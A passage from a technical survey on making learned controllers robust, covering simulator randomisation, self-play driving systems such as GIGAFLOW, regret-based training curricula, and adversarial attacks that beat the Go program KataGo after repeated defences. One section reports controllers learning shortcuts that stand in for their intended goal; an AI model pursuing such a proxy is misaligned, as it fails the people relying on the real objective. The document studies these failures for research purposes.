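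Their own method replaces the fitted parameters with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state. The network learns first from simulation and then from about 30 minutes of data from the robot in its new conditions, and the controller trains inside this learned model. In simulation, the success rate was 97% with the load and 99% on the slippery surface. On the physical robot, the controller trained on narrow ranges failed all five trials in each condition, while the adapted one succeeded in four out of five with the load and five out of five on oiled ground. The result on oiled ground is encouraging, but a controller with a true success rate of 55% would succeed in all five trials about one time in 20. The hardware trials did not include training on wide ranges, RMA or the fitted simulator, so those methods were compared only in simulation.

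A learned model introduces its own errors. When Dai and colleagues trained one on data from a single controller, it predicted steady walking under another controller, but the robot fell immediately. They therefore collected data with 20 different controllers. That is practical for a small robot, but nobody could safely gather half an hour of data from a lorry using controllers that may lose control of it.

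*AdaDexTrack* (2026), a system for robot hands, combines measurement and randomisation. Its developers measure the stiffness and damping of each joint, then use wider ranges for the mass, friction and bounciness of the objects it will hold. This is sensible because a manufacturer can measure its own machine before delivery, but not everything the machine will later pick up.

### Missing effects and rare combinations

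Randomisation can only vary what the simulator models. Bjelonic and colleagues' ANYmal robot ran at about 4 m/s in simulation but only 3 m/s in reality, because the battery could not supply more current. The simulator did not include this limit, so wider ranges for friction or inertia would not have prepared the controller for it. The omission made ANYmal slower than expected, but a similar one could cause a crash in an emergency manoeuvre.

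A designer also has to choose the ranges, which Lee and Lee identify as the drawback of doing without an adversary. ADR removes much of the tuning, but the designer still picks its settings and thresholds. It also widens a range when the controller copes with it, whether or not real machines behave that way. For example, no real robot hand will operate under gravity of 6 m/s², though training under it may help the controller handle other conditions.

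Random sampling can also miss failures that require several bad settings at once. Suppose a controller fails only when five independent settings all fall in their worst tenth, for example a heavy load, low friction, a long delay, a weak motor and a noisy sensor. The probability is (1/10)⁵, or one episode in 100,000. Ferede and colleagues trained each network for 100 million steps, which is about 83,000 full-length episodes. A run of that length has a 43% chance of never drawing the combination. ADR's edge tests help only a little, because a test that fixes one of these settings at its worst value leaves the other four to chance and draws the combination only once in 10,000 times.

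On a real machine, the five settings may not be independent. A cold morning can thicken the grease, weaken the battery and ice the ground at once, so that combination could be far more common in use than in training. Sampling related settings jointly would correct this, if the designer knows they are related.

Song observes that learning the last 10% of situations is often much harder than learning the first 90%. *Fail2Progress* (2025) measured the benefit of targeting known failures instead of drawing situations at random. It trained a model to predict how a robot's actions affect several objects, for use in planning rather than as a reinforcement-learning controller. When the training data used randomised objects and surroundings, the robot succeeded in 59% of trials with three objects and 36% with seven. When the data was generated to resemble the robot's earlier failures, it succeeded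 in 90% and 82%. Each figure comes from 100 trials. The advantage grew with the number of objects, which is consistent with random draws increasingly missing the combinations that matter.

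## Filling the simulator with copies of the controller

Domain randomisation varies the car and the road, but the other drivers in a simulator usually follow a recording or a simple rule. In self-play, one neural network drives every car on a simulated road and learns from all of them at once. Each car has its own destination, size and driving style. Merges and blockages arise without being scripted, because cars bound for different exits cross each other's paths and a crash can block the road, forcing other cars to find a way round. The traffic also becomes more competent as the controller does. No car is rewarded for making another fail, so self-play diversifies scenarios without making the traffic deliberately hostile.

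### How GIGAFLOW makes its copies differ

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, took this idea to a far larger scale than earlier driving research. GIGAFLOW, the simulator they built at Apple, runs 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. The roads come from eight CARLA maps with 136 km of road in total, which the program stretches, skews and mirrors into 128 variants. It places the cars at random and gives each one a destination and up to three waypoints. Many other settings vary too:

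| Setting | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Vehicle length | 0.8 to 7 m |
| Vehicle width | 0.8 to 3 m |
| Distance at which a goal counts as reached | 2 to 12 m |
| Traffic lights | Random timings, and none at all in 20% of episodes |
| Drivers who occasionally fail to see other vehicles | Up to 5% |
| Drivers who sometimes brake sharply for no reason | Up to 10% |

The reward adds points for reaching goals and keeping to the lane. It subtracts points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and running red lights. The program draws many of the weights at random for each car. Reaching a goal always earns 1 point, for example, but a collision costs

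α + 0.1v

where v is the car's speed in metres per second and α is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 m/s, a car with α = 0 loses only as much in a crash as it gains from one goal, while a car with α = 3 loses four times as much. The network therefore learns both reckless and careful driving. It receives the weights of the car it is driving, but not those of the cars around it. It sees the position, direction, speed and size of up to 20 nearby vehicles and has to allow for the chance that any of them is reckless. After training, an engineer can make the same network drive carefully by choosing the weights.

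A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, about 9,500 years of driving, and takes eight GPUs just under ten days. The researchers estimate that training costs less than $5 per million km, which puts the full run at no more than about $8,000. Some skills appeared only late in the run. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, cars from the far lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion, every car got through reliably.

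Most of this experience is ordinary driving, which, according to Liu and Feng, obscures the information in rare events. GIGAFLOW therefore filters steps by their advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse the chosen action was than expected. It discards steps whose advantage is smaller in magnitude than 1% of a running average of the largest values. This removes about 80% of the data and more than doubles the training speed.

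### Scores on benchmarks it had not trained for

The finished controller beat the best published results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recorded traffic. It had not trained on any recorded driving. The CARLA result is less independent than the other two because the controller trained on altered versions of CARLA's roads.

On nuPlan with reacting traffic, the controller scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Its developers judged fault themselves and blamed none of these collisions on the controller. They attributed nine to impossible starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving, and two to other drivers who ran red lights. In Waymax, the controller had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the developers held it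 responsible for five.

Two later systems score slightly higher on nuPlan. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) also uses self-play, but trains on nuPlan's road maps and adds scripted crashed cars, roadworks, jaywalkers and cars that follow simple rules. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the car maker Xiaomi EV, starts with a controller called DriveRL, which normally trains by driving a single car through recorded or rule-following traffic.

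| Controller | Material from nuPlan used in training | Other traffic in training | Hardware | nuPlan score, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | None | Copies | 8 GPUs, just under 10 days | 93.8 |
| TerraZero | Road maps | Copies and scripted road users | 16 GPUs | 94.19 |
| DriveRL | Maps, recorded scenes and goals | Recorded or rule-following | 96 GPUs, about 21 hours | 94.25 |

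These scores are too close to rank the three systems. Jaeger and colleagues' controller is further behind at 90.6, although the DriveZero paper lists it at 93.12, possibly for a different version.

The developers of OpenGigaflow, an open-source system from late 2026, also report near-leading results after training only on CARLA maps. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes another attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW with open-source software. It made several major changes to the training process, and its controllers did not match GIGAFLOW's performance. Copying the general method may not be enough. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also had to remove many rare simulator bugs, such as gaps under a millimetre wide between neighbouring lanes, because these had come to dominate the recorded failures.

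### Which kind of variety matters

DriveRL's score shows that a controller can reach the top of the nuPlan benchmark without self-play. The Xiaomi team also trained versions in which copies of the controller drove some of the other cars, and found little benefit on nuPlan. They attribute this to the benchmark's rule-following traffic, which does not reward more natural interaction. They use self-play for real-world deployment. Their explanation is plausible, but the nuPlan results are not evidence that self-play helps there.

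GIGAFLOW's result is better evidence for self-play. It scored only half a point below DriveRL, even though DriveRL trained with the two kinds of traffic that nuPlan uses, recorded and rule-following, and GIGAFLOW trained with neither. Training among varied copies of itself can evidently prepare a controller for at least some traffic that was absent from its training.

To test whether the variety of roads matters, Wu and colleagues trained separate controllers on maps from different sources and tested each on Waymo's roads and in several nuPlan cities. The controller trained on five synthetic CARLA towns had an average safety score of 0.722, compared with 0.740 for the best controller, although some of the others trained on maps from hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes. A controller trained only on American roads drove about as realistically in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, as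 one whose training included Singapore (realism scores of 0.747 and 0.748). Cobbe and colleagues' game controllers needed thousands of levels to generalise this well. On a shared road, the other cars probably supply much of the variety that new levels supplied in the game.

Wu and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on their randomisation scheme rather than on the amount of map data. Their experiment supports the claim that transfer doesn't depend on the amount of map data, but it can't show that randomisation is responsible, because every controller in the comparison used the same scheme. Training a controller with identical cars and fixed reward weights would have tested this.

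Their results on InterPlan raise a similar problem. This benchmark modifies nuPlan scenes to create eight kinds of unusual situation. TerraZero scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner, which was rule-based. Wu and colleagues credit the scripted road users, but they report no version trained without these road users. Three of the eight situations (roadworks, accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians) have direct counterparts in TerraZero's training, so InterPlan is only partly a held-out test. The average score doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the other five.

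Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give the most detail on an ablation in which they removed the filter and trained the system again with about 30% of the full computing budget. Without the filter, the controller levelled off at a substantially lower score on a CARLA benchmark and failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time. Even within GIGAFLOW's own simulator, the result therefore depended on which experience the controller learned from, as well as on scale and variety.

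### Cameras, lidar and the physical car

GIGAFLOW, TerraZero and DriveRL all receive the positions of other road users as numbers, so they don't have to interpret camera or lidar data. GIGAFLOW's training adds some noise and randomly hides 40 to 50% of the map points. The nuPlan and Waymax tests also contain errors, because software derived their scenes from real sensor data. Traffic lights may be wrong or missing, and obstacles sometimes appear at the last moment. GIGAFLOW handled these errors well, which the researchers credit partly to training with missing lights, but a live perception system can make many other errors. The researchers excused some nuPlan collisions as sensor noise. Some of these were impossible to avoid, such as those in which another road user appeared inside the car's own outline, but collisions caused by sensor errors would still count on a real road.

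*DriveZero* uses DriveRL as a teacher and trains a second network to reproduce its planned paths from recorded camera images. On the standard test of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans from recorded scenes, the camera network scored 94.8 and the teacher 95.8. On a harder version that also tests displaced starting positions, they scored 51.5 and 55.6. The camera network never drives during training, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own errors. HUGSIM, a stricter test, generates new camera images as the car moves. A version of the network trained with extra simulated scenes scored 46.6 there, which *DriveZero* presents as the best result so far.

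*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a camera network by having copies of it drive on a shared simulated road. The copies see simple rendered images, and a teacher with access to exact positions supplies the correct actions for the situations they reach. According to the paper, earlier self-play in driving had used only lists of positions and similar data. The system scored 50.1 on the harder NAVSIM test, slightly below a camera network that never drove during training. The two networks differ in other ways, so the lower score does not show that driving during training failed to help.

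The physics is also simplified. GIGAFLOW gives the controller the strength of its car's response to the throttle and steering, so the controller never has to work this out from experience, as it would on an icy road. Wu and colleagues likewise say that randomisation alone doesn't fully resolve differences in tyre friction and suspension.

### Drivers who are not copies

The reacting cars in nuPlan follow the centre of their lane and set their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model:

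acceleration = a·[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its preferred speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* the gap it considers safe, and a its maximum acceleration. A car travelling at two thirds of its preferred speed with twice the safe gap accelerates at 0.55a. If another car cuts in and leaves half the safe gap, the first car brakes at 3.2a. An annoyed driver might speed up to close the gap, but the simulated car never does, so the benchmark can overrate a controller that forces its way in.

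Recorded human driving is also a poor baseline in this traffic. *DriveZero* reports that replaying the human driver's path scores 93.53 when the other cars replay their paths too, but 80.32 when they react, because a recording can't respond to cars that have moved from their recorded positions. A controller that beats the replay by 14 points in reactive traffic therefore doesn't necessarily drive better than a person.

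In one GIGAFLOW test, all 50 cars on the road were driven by copies of the controller. The researchers gave every copy careful reward weights, removed the noise from the cars' movements and restored normal traffic lights. Each car travelled more than 3 million km on average, or 17.5 years of driving, before it hit something or left the road. American drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. In Waymax, where the other drivers were not copies, the controller had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenes, or 98 hours of driving. That is one collision every half hour, or one every 20 hours if only the five that the researchers accept are counted. The Waymax scenes are probably busier than average driving, and some began with a collision already under way, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. Even so, the 17.5-year figure is evidence about traffic made up entirely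 of careful copies, and only weak evidence about mixed traffic.

Copies can come to rely on each other's habits. Suppose two cars reach a narrow gap together. They never collide if all copies let the car on the left go first, or if all copies let the car on the right go first. Both habits get a perfect score in self-play, but a driver with one habit who meets a driver with the other may crash or wait forever. GIGAFLOW's hidden driving styles and erratic drivers discourage such habits by making them less reliable. This variety is limited, though, because all the styles come from one network and the erratic drivers make only two kinds of mistake. Go programs trained by self-play have a related weakness against opponents whose play is unlike their own.

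A Waymo benchmark measures how human-like simulated traffic is by comparing it with recorded traffic. Cars that never move score 0.501 and the recorded drivers score 0.722. GIGAFLOW scored 0.619 and TerraZero 0.632, a little over halfway between the two. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play controllers may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Its method adds a reward for actions that are likely under a model of human driving. In a later edition of the Waymo benchmark, SPACeR scored almost the same as TerraZero for overall realism. In the closest of 32 attempts, its cars were on average 4.1 metres from where the real drivers had been, compared with 6.1 metres for TerraZero's, but their collision rate was six times as high (0.036 compared with 0.006). Each controller drove all the simulated vehicles in that test, so the collision rates do not show which one would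 be safer among human drivers.

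## Choosing which scenarios to train on

GIGAFLOW discarded about 80% of its driving experience because the controller had little to learn from it. Choosing scenarios more carefully can avoid some of this waste. Random choice becomes less efficient as training progresses, because the controller has already mastered most of the scenarios it meets. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) notes that many uniformly sampled game levels contribute little to learning. Always choosing the worst scenario can also waste training, because that scenario may be impossible. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated both problems with programs that build mazes. Placing walls at random rarely produced anything like a maze, while a program rewarded for the controller's failures made the goal unreachable.

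### Regret

Regret is how far a controller's return falls short of the best achievable return, so it is high only where the controller could do better. The following invented example assumes that the higher of the two scores on each road is the best achievable.

| Road | Fast controller's score | Careful controller's score | Fast controller's regret | Careful controller's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
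| Dry | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Icy | 20 | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both controllers score 0 on the blocked road, so their worst-case scores are equal. The fast controller has a maximum regret of 50 and the careful one has 20, so minimax regret, the objective that minimises the maximum regret, selects the careful one. The fast controller would have the higher average score if dry roads were more than 2.5 times as common as icy ones.

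Like the min-max objective, minimax regret does not account for how often each scenario occurs. It also depends on the best achievable score in each scenario. If some controller could score 95 on ice, the maximum regrets would rise to 75 and 25.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if success and failure scores are clearly separated and some controller can succeed in every solvable scenario, minimax regret will select such a controller. Suppose every success earns 90 to 100 points and every failure earns 0 to 10. A controller that succeeds in every solvable scenario never has a regret above 10. Any controller that fails in a solvable scenario has a regret of at least 80 there, so minimax regret rules it out.

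A controller can have high regret on a scenario and still be unable to improve. If a car's controller can't distinguish ice from dry road until the car brakes, it may be unable to match the best score on both, and some regret will remain however long it trains. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which training stagnated because the controller could not always learn from scenarios with high regret.

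### A scenario designer and two learners

Dennis and colleagues' method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three neural networks. A designer builds a maze by placing the starting point, the goal and then one piece of wall at a time. Two learners, the protagonist and the antagonist, each attempt the maze several times. The protagonist is the controller that the researchers want to keep. The estimated regret is

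antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

The designer and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The designer's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return, so returns of 0.8 and 0.3 give it a reward of 0.5. It gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both learners score 0. If faster solutions earn higher returns, the designer's reward is highest for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The designer therefore has to build harder mazes as the protagonist improves.

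Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist minimises the maximum regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the designer and the antagonist can't increase that regret by acting together, but training isn't guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

"Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design" tested five controllers per method, with ten trials each, in mazes that people had designed. Controllers trained with PAIRED solved 40% of trials in a maze called Labyrinth and 18% in a harder one. Controllers trained against a worst-case designer solved 10% of trials in Labyrinth and none in the harder maze, and those trained on random layouts solved none in either. PAIRED was clearly better than both alternatives, but it still failed most trials in each maze.

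In a second experiment, an adversary applied torques to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The torque limit rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength. A worst-case adversary then drove the robot's return to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible, and the resulting controllers coped better with new masses and friction levels. An adversary with a smaller fixed budget, like Pinto and colleagues', might have done better than the worst-case adversary in this comparison.

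PAIRED depends on the antagonist's performance being a good estimate of what is achievable. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that this assumption failed in a car-racing game. The designer produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist drove poorly even on simple tracks. Training on random tracks worked better.

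### Replaying and editing levels

In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) describe an algorithm that chooses training levels without a designer. It keeps a list of the levels the controller has played, and each episode uses either a new random level or one from the list. After the episode, the algorithm scores the level by the average size of the network's errors in predicting return. On a level at the edge of the controller's ability, results keep changing, so the predictions are often wrong. On levels the controller always solves or always fails, the predictions should become accurate and the score should fall.

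The probability of replaying a level is

(1 − ρ)·P_score + ρ·P_stale

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. P_score depends on the level's rank. In the simplest setting it is proportional to 1/rank, so three levels would have probabilities of 55%, 27% and 18%. P_stale grows with the time since the controller last played the level. This matters because the controller may have changed a lot since the algorithm calculated the old score.

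"Prioritized Level Replay" trained controllers on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested them on unseen levels. Compared with sampling training levels uniformly, prioritizing which levels to replay significantly improved results in ten games. Combining this approach with a method that alters the game images during training raised the average test return more than 76% above the standard baseline.

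Jiang, Dennis and colleagues point out, however, that prediction error differs from regret and can favour controllers whose results vary a lot. Their robust version of level replay uses estimates of regret instead. It trains the controller only on replayed levels and uses new random levels only for scoring, because training on random levels pulls the controller back towards good average performance. The researchers also give a bound on maximum regret, which applies only at equilibrium. If returns range from 0 to 100 and half of training uses random levels, the bound allows maximum regret to be 100 points above its lowest possible value, which guarantees nothing. The margin falls to 20 points when a tenth of training uses random levels, and to zero when none does.

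In the car-racing game, the controllers trained on random tracks drawn through up to 12 points and were then tested on copies of 20 Formula One circuits that are too complex to draw that way. Over ten training runs, the robust version scored significantly higher than the original, although it trained on half as much data. Both did better than uniform sampling.

Replay can only reuse levels that a generator has produced, so it works poorly if useful levels are very rare. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduces adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels (ACCEL), which makes small random changes to levels with high estimated regret. In a maze, for example, it might add or remove a piece of wall. ACCEL then runs the current controller on the edited level and keeps the level if its estimated regret is high enough. Repeated edits can quickly produce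 complex levels that random generation would rarely find.

ACCEL relies on similar levels having similar regret. This can fail, since one extra piece of wall may block the only route to the goal and reduce the true regret to zero. Testing each edited level should remove such cases if the regret estimate is accurate.

### Estimated regret and learnability

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best achievable return, which usually means solving the scenario first. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) reports that level replay still typically relies on one of two estimates. Positive value loss averages the network's prediction errors, counting only those where the result was better than predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) subtracts the predicted return from the highest return the controller has obtained on that level.

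MaxMC can rank levels in the wrong order. Suppose success earns 1 point and failure 0. On a level the controller always solves, the network predicts 0.7, so MaxMC estimates the regret as 0.3 when it is actually 0. On a solvable level where the controller has always failed, the network predicts 0.1, so MaxMC estimates the regret as −0.1 when it is actually 1. The algorithm would therefore replay the level the controller has already mastered.

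Rutherford and colleagues looked for this problem in a simulated robot that navigates with a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from ones the controller never solved to ones it always solved. If p is the controller's success rate on a level, they define the level's learnability as

p(1 − p)

A scenario's learnability is the controller's success rate multiplied by its failure rate. The success rate is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and the failure rate is the room for improvement. Learnability is 0.25 when the controller succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds in 10% or 90% of attempts, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

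MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered levels also received priority. The researchers suspect that the robot's limited view makes returns hard to predict.

Sampling for learnability (SFL) measures success rates directly. With its default settings, SFL runs the current controller on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of each training batch comes from these levels and half from new random ones. After 50 updates, SFL selects a new set.

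To test robustness, the researchers ran each controller ten times on each of 10,000 random but solvable levels and selected the levels where it did worst. They ran it again on those levels so that bad luck in the first runs wouldn't bias the result. With a single robot, every method had a similar average success rate over all levels, but SFL did better than random sampling and the regret-based methods on the worst levels. With four robots sharing a map, the regret-based methods did no better than random sampling, and SFL did better than all of them.

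Another comparison suggests that regret is a sound basis for selecting levels and that the problem was in how it was estimated. The researchers ran the same selection procedure on only solvable levels, with 1 − p as the score. On these levels the score is close to the true regret, and it performed as well as SFL. When they included impossible levels, it performed poorly because it gave those levels the highest priority.

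SFL applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, although the researchers suggest that the variance of the return could replace p(1 − p) in other tasks. It can also miss scenarios that matter for safety. A solvable scenario gets a learnability score of zero if the controller always fails it. If the score is estimated from ten attempts, a scenario with a 1% success rate will also get zero about 90% of the time. A scenario that the controller fails once in 1,000 attempts has a learnability of about 0.001, so SFL will train on harder scenarios instead. That makes sense while the controller is learning the basic task, but it won't help much in reducing a crash rate from one in a thousand to one in a million.

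### Solvable traffic and predicted failures

Running a controller thousands of times to choose its training scenarios may take too long in a slow simulator. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network to predict the controller's success. The paper's driving system, AlignADV, combines this predictor with a generator that avoids impossible traffic. Like CAT, the generator starts with 32 candidate paths for another car.

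A rule-based driver first tries each candidate path, which counts as solvable if the driver avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route. The researchers then retrain the generator on pairs of solvable and unsolvable paths to make solvable ones more likely. After retraining, unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, and the solvable share rose from 96.05% to 99.87%. These figures match 32 candidates for each of the study's 480 recorded scenes, so they appear to cover all the candidates. The unsolvable share may have been higher among the dangerous paths that CAT selects for training.

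The solvability test can be wrong in both directions. The rule-based driver knows exactly where the other cars will go, so the test may accept an encounter that no controller could foresee. Like the one in the SAGE study, this driver doesn't swerve to avoid collisions, so the test may also reject survivable encounters.

The second part of AlignADV predicts the controller's probability of success, p̂, in each scenario. The predictor's inputs are the controller's actions in 149 standard situations and in situations from earlier runs of that scenario, along with estimates of how good those actions are. Training then chooses scenarios with probability proportional to 1 − p̂, so a scenario with a predicted success rate of 10% is chosen nine times as often as one with 90%. Although the paper emphasises learnability, this rule differs from p(1 − p) and is closer to Rutherford and colleagues' near-exact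 regret score. Both need impossible scenarios to be rare. The predictor was right in about 73% of all cases, and in 88.5% of the tenth of cases with the lowest p̂.

The researchers trained on 382 recorded scenes and tested on 98 others. The table gives crash rates and the number of training steps needed to bring the rate in ordinary traffic below 16%.

| Training scenarios | How training chose them | Crash rate, ordinary traffic (%) | Crash rate, adversarial traffic (%) | Training steps |
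|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | At random | 18.65 | 40.31 | Not reached in 1 million |
| CAT | At random | 15.95 | 35.77 | 950,002 |
| Solvable | At random | 14.79 | 33.27 | 692,842 |
| Solvable | By fixed difficulty | 14.70 | 35.50 | 876,497 |
| Solvable | By past results | 14.85 | 34.97 | 913,249 |
| Solvable | By predicted failure | 11.80 | 31.37 | 564,274 |

Training on solvable scenarios lowered the crash rate by 1.2 percentage points in ordinary traffic and 2.5 in adversarial traffic. Choosing among them by predicted failure lowered it by a further 3.0 and 1.9 points. Selection therefore accounts for most of the gain in ordinary traffic, while solvability accounts for slightly more than half in adversarial traffic. Solvability also accounts for most of the reduction in training steps, which was 27% with solvable scenarios alone and 41% with the predictor added. The step counts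 appear to exclude the simulations needed to train the predictor and the generator.

The separate gains are uncertain because the 1.2-point gain is smaller than the reported spread between training runs, and three percentage points is about three of the 98 test scenes. Mei and colleagues report no version that combines CAT's original scenarios with the predictor, so the experiment doesn't test whether better selection would help without the solvability step. Choosing scenarios by fixed difficulty or past results was no better than random choice in ordinary traffic and worse in adversarial traffic, so the benefit evidently depends on an up-to-date estimate of the controller's ability. The best version still crashed in nearly 12% of ordinary scenes, which lasted nine seconds each.

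### Minimising regret to prevent shortcuts

A controller that has learned a shortcut has high regret in scenarios where the shortcut fails, so searching for high-regret scenarios might find them even if nobody knows what the shortcut is. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) tested whether training on such scenarios prevents the kind of failure seen in CoinRun, where controllers ran past the coin. In the main example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze, so the shortcut is to go to that corner.

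The first theorem concerns ordinary training. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and training stops at a controller whose average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a controller that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop at that controller. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

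The second theorem guarantees that if training gets within 0.02 of the lowest possible maximum regret, the controller's return will be within 0.02 of the best possible on any mixture of levels. A controller that sees the whole maze could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. If regret is at most 0.02 on every level, its average over any mixture of levels is also at most 0.02. In partly observed tasks, the guarantee also has to allow for regret that no controller can avoid.

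Training to maximize the worst-case return doesn't give the same protection. As with the blocked road, if some maze has no reachable cheese, every controller has a worst-case return of zero, including one that ignores cheese.

The experiments used three grid mazes. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the shortcut was to go to the dish. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests task. The researchers varied the share of training levels that exposed the shortcut from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the controllers on levels that exposed it. They compared random sampling with two regret-based methods, robust level replay and ACCEL. Each regret-based method used either the best return seen so far or the exact best return, which a separate program calculated by solving the maze.

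Controllers trained on randomly sampled levels kept using the shortcut until about 10% of the levels exposed it in the corner and keys tasks, or 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods prevented this failure when 1% of levels exposed the shortcut. ACCEL with exact best returns was highly robust in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 exposed the shortcut.

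The practical methods failed when revealing levels were very rare. Replay seldom encountered one, and the main version of ACCEL could not create them because its edits never separated the shortcut from the real goal. In a further test with edits that could separate the two, ACCEL prevented the failure even when none of the original training levels were revealing.

The other failure came from estimating regret. In the keys task, ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it used the best return seen so far as its estimate of what was achievable. The revealing levels had three chests instead of ten, so the controller was unlikely to earn a high return there by chance. The estimate stayed too low, and the levels seemed to offer little room for improvement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's freedom to edit levels then made its choice of levels worse.

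A program can easily compute the exact best achievable return in a small maze, but no comparable program exists for traffic, so a driving system would have to rely on estimates like the ones that failed here. The second theorem also assumes that the generator can produce the revealing scenarios and that the reward is correct in them. For example, a regret-based method could correct a reliance like PlanT 2.0's on traffic cones only if its generator could remove the cones and its reward still penalised hitting the warning sign.

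## Defences that hold against known attacks and fail against new ones

A controller trained on scenarios that expose a weakness may learn to handle only those scenarios. The most persistent tests of this come from the board game Go, where researchers have repeatedly trained new adversaries against programs after developers fixed earlier failures.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and it plays better with more search steps, called visits.

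In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary trained first against early, weaker versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones, learning only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

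The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, and it won 99.9% of games. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. This blocked the attack, but a new adversary trained against the repaired program found a different weakness.

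*Adversarial policies in Go*, a website that accompanies the research, describes this second attack. The adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo misses many chances to save its ring, and its network still predicts a win many moves after the position is lost.

The cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Against the unrepaired version, it won 72% of games even at ten million visits per move. The adversary is otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. Human experts have learned the attack and can use it to beat several superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help.

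### Three attempts at a defence

David Wu, who created KataGo, began adding the cyclic pattern to its training in December 2022. According to *Early adversarial training*, about 0.1% of the games KataGo played against itself started from positions where the attack was already under way. After this training, the original adversary no longer beat KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives the results, mostly at search settings far above the 64 visits at which the team considers KataGo superhuman.

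| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42 |
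| After nine rounds of attack and defence | "Atari" cyclic | 512 | 81 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | "Atari" cyclic | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78 |

The retrained cyclic attacks on KataGo differ only slightly from the original attack. *Beyond the Board*, an account from the research institute FAR.AI, concludes from the 65% and 27% win rates that attacks had become harder but the defence was incomplete.

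The gift attack exploits a new kind of failure. To encourage exploration, its adversary's training started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic pattern. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that capture, and a group that KataGo had effectively killed comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The adversary's training took 6% as much computation as KataGo's, but its win rate fell as KataGo searched more.

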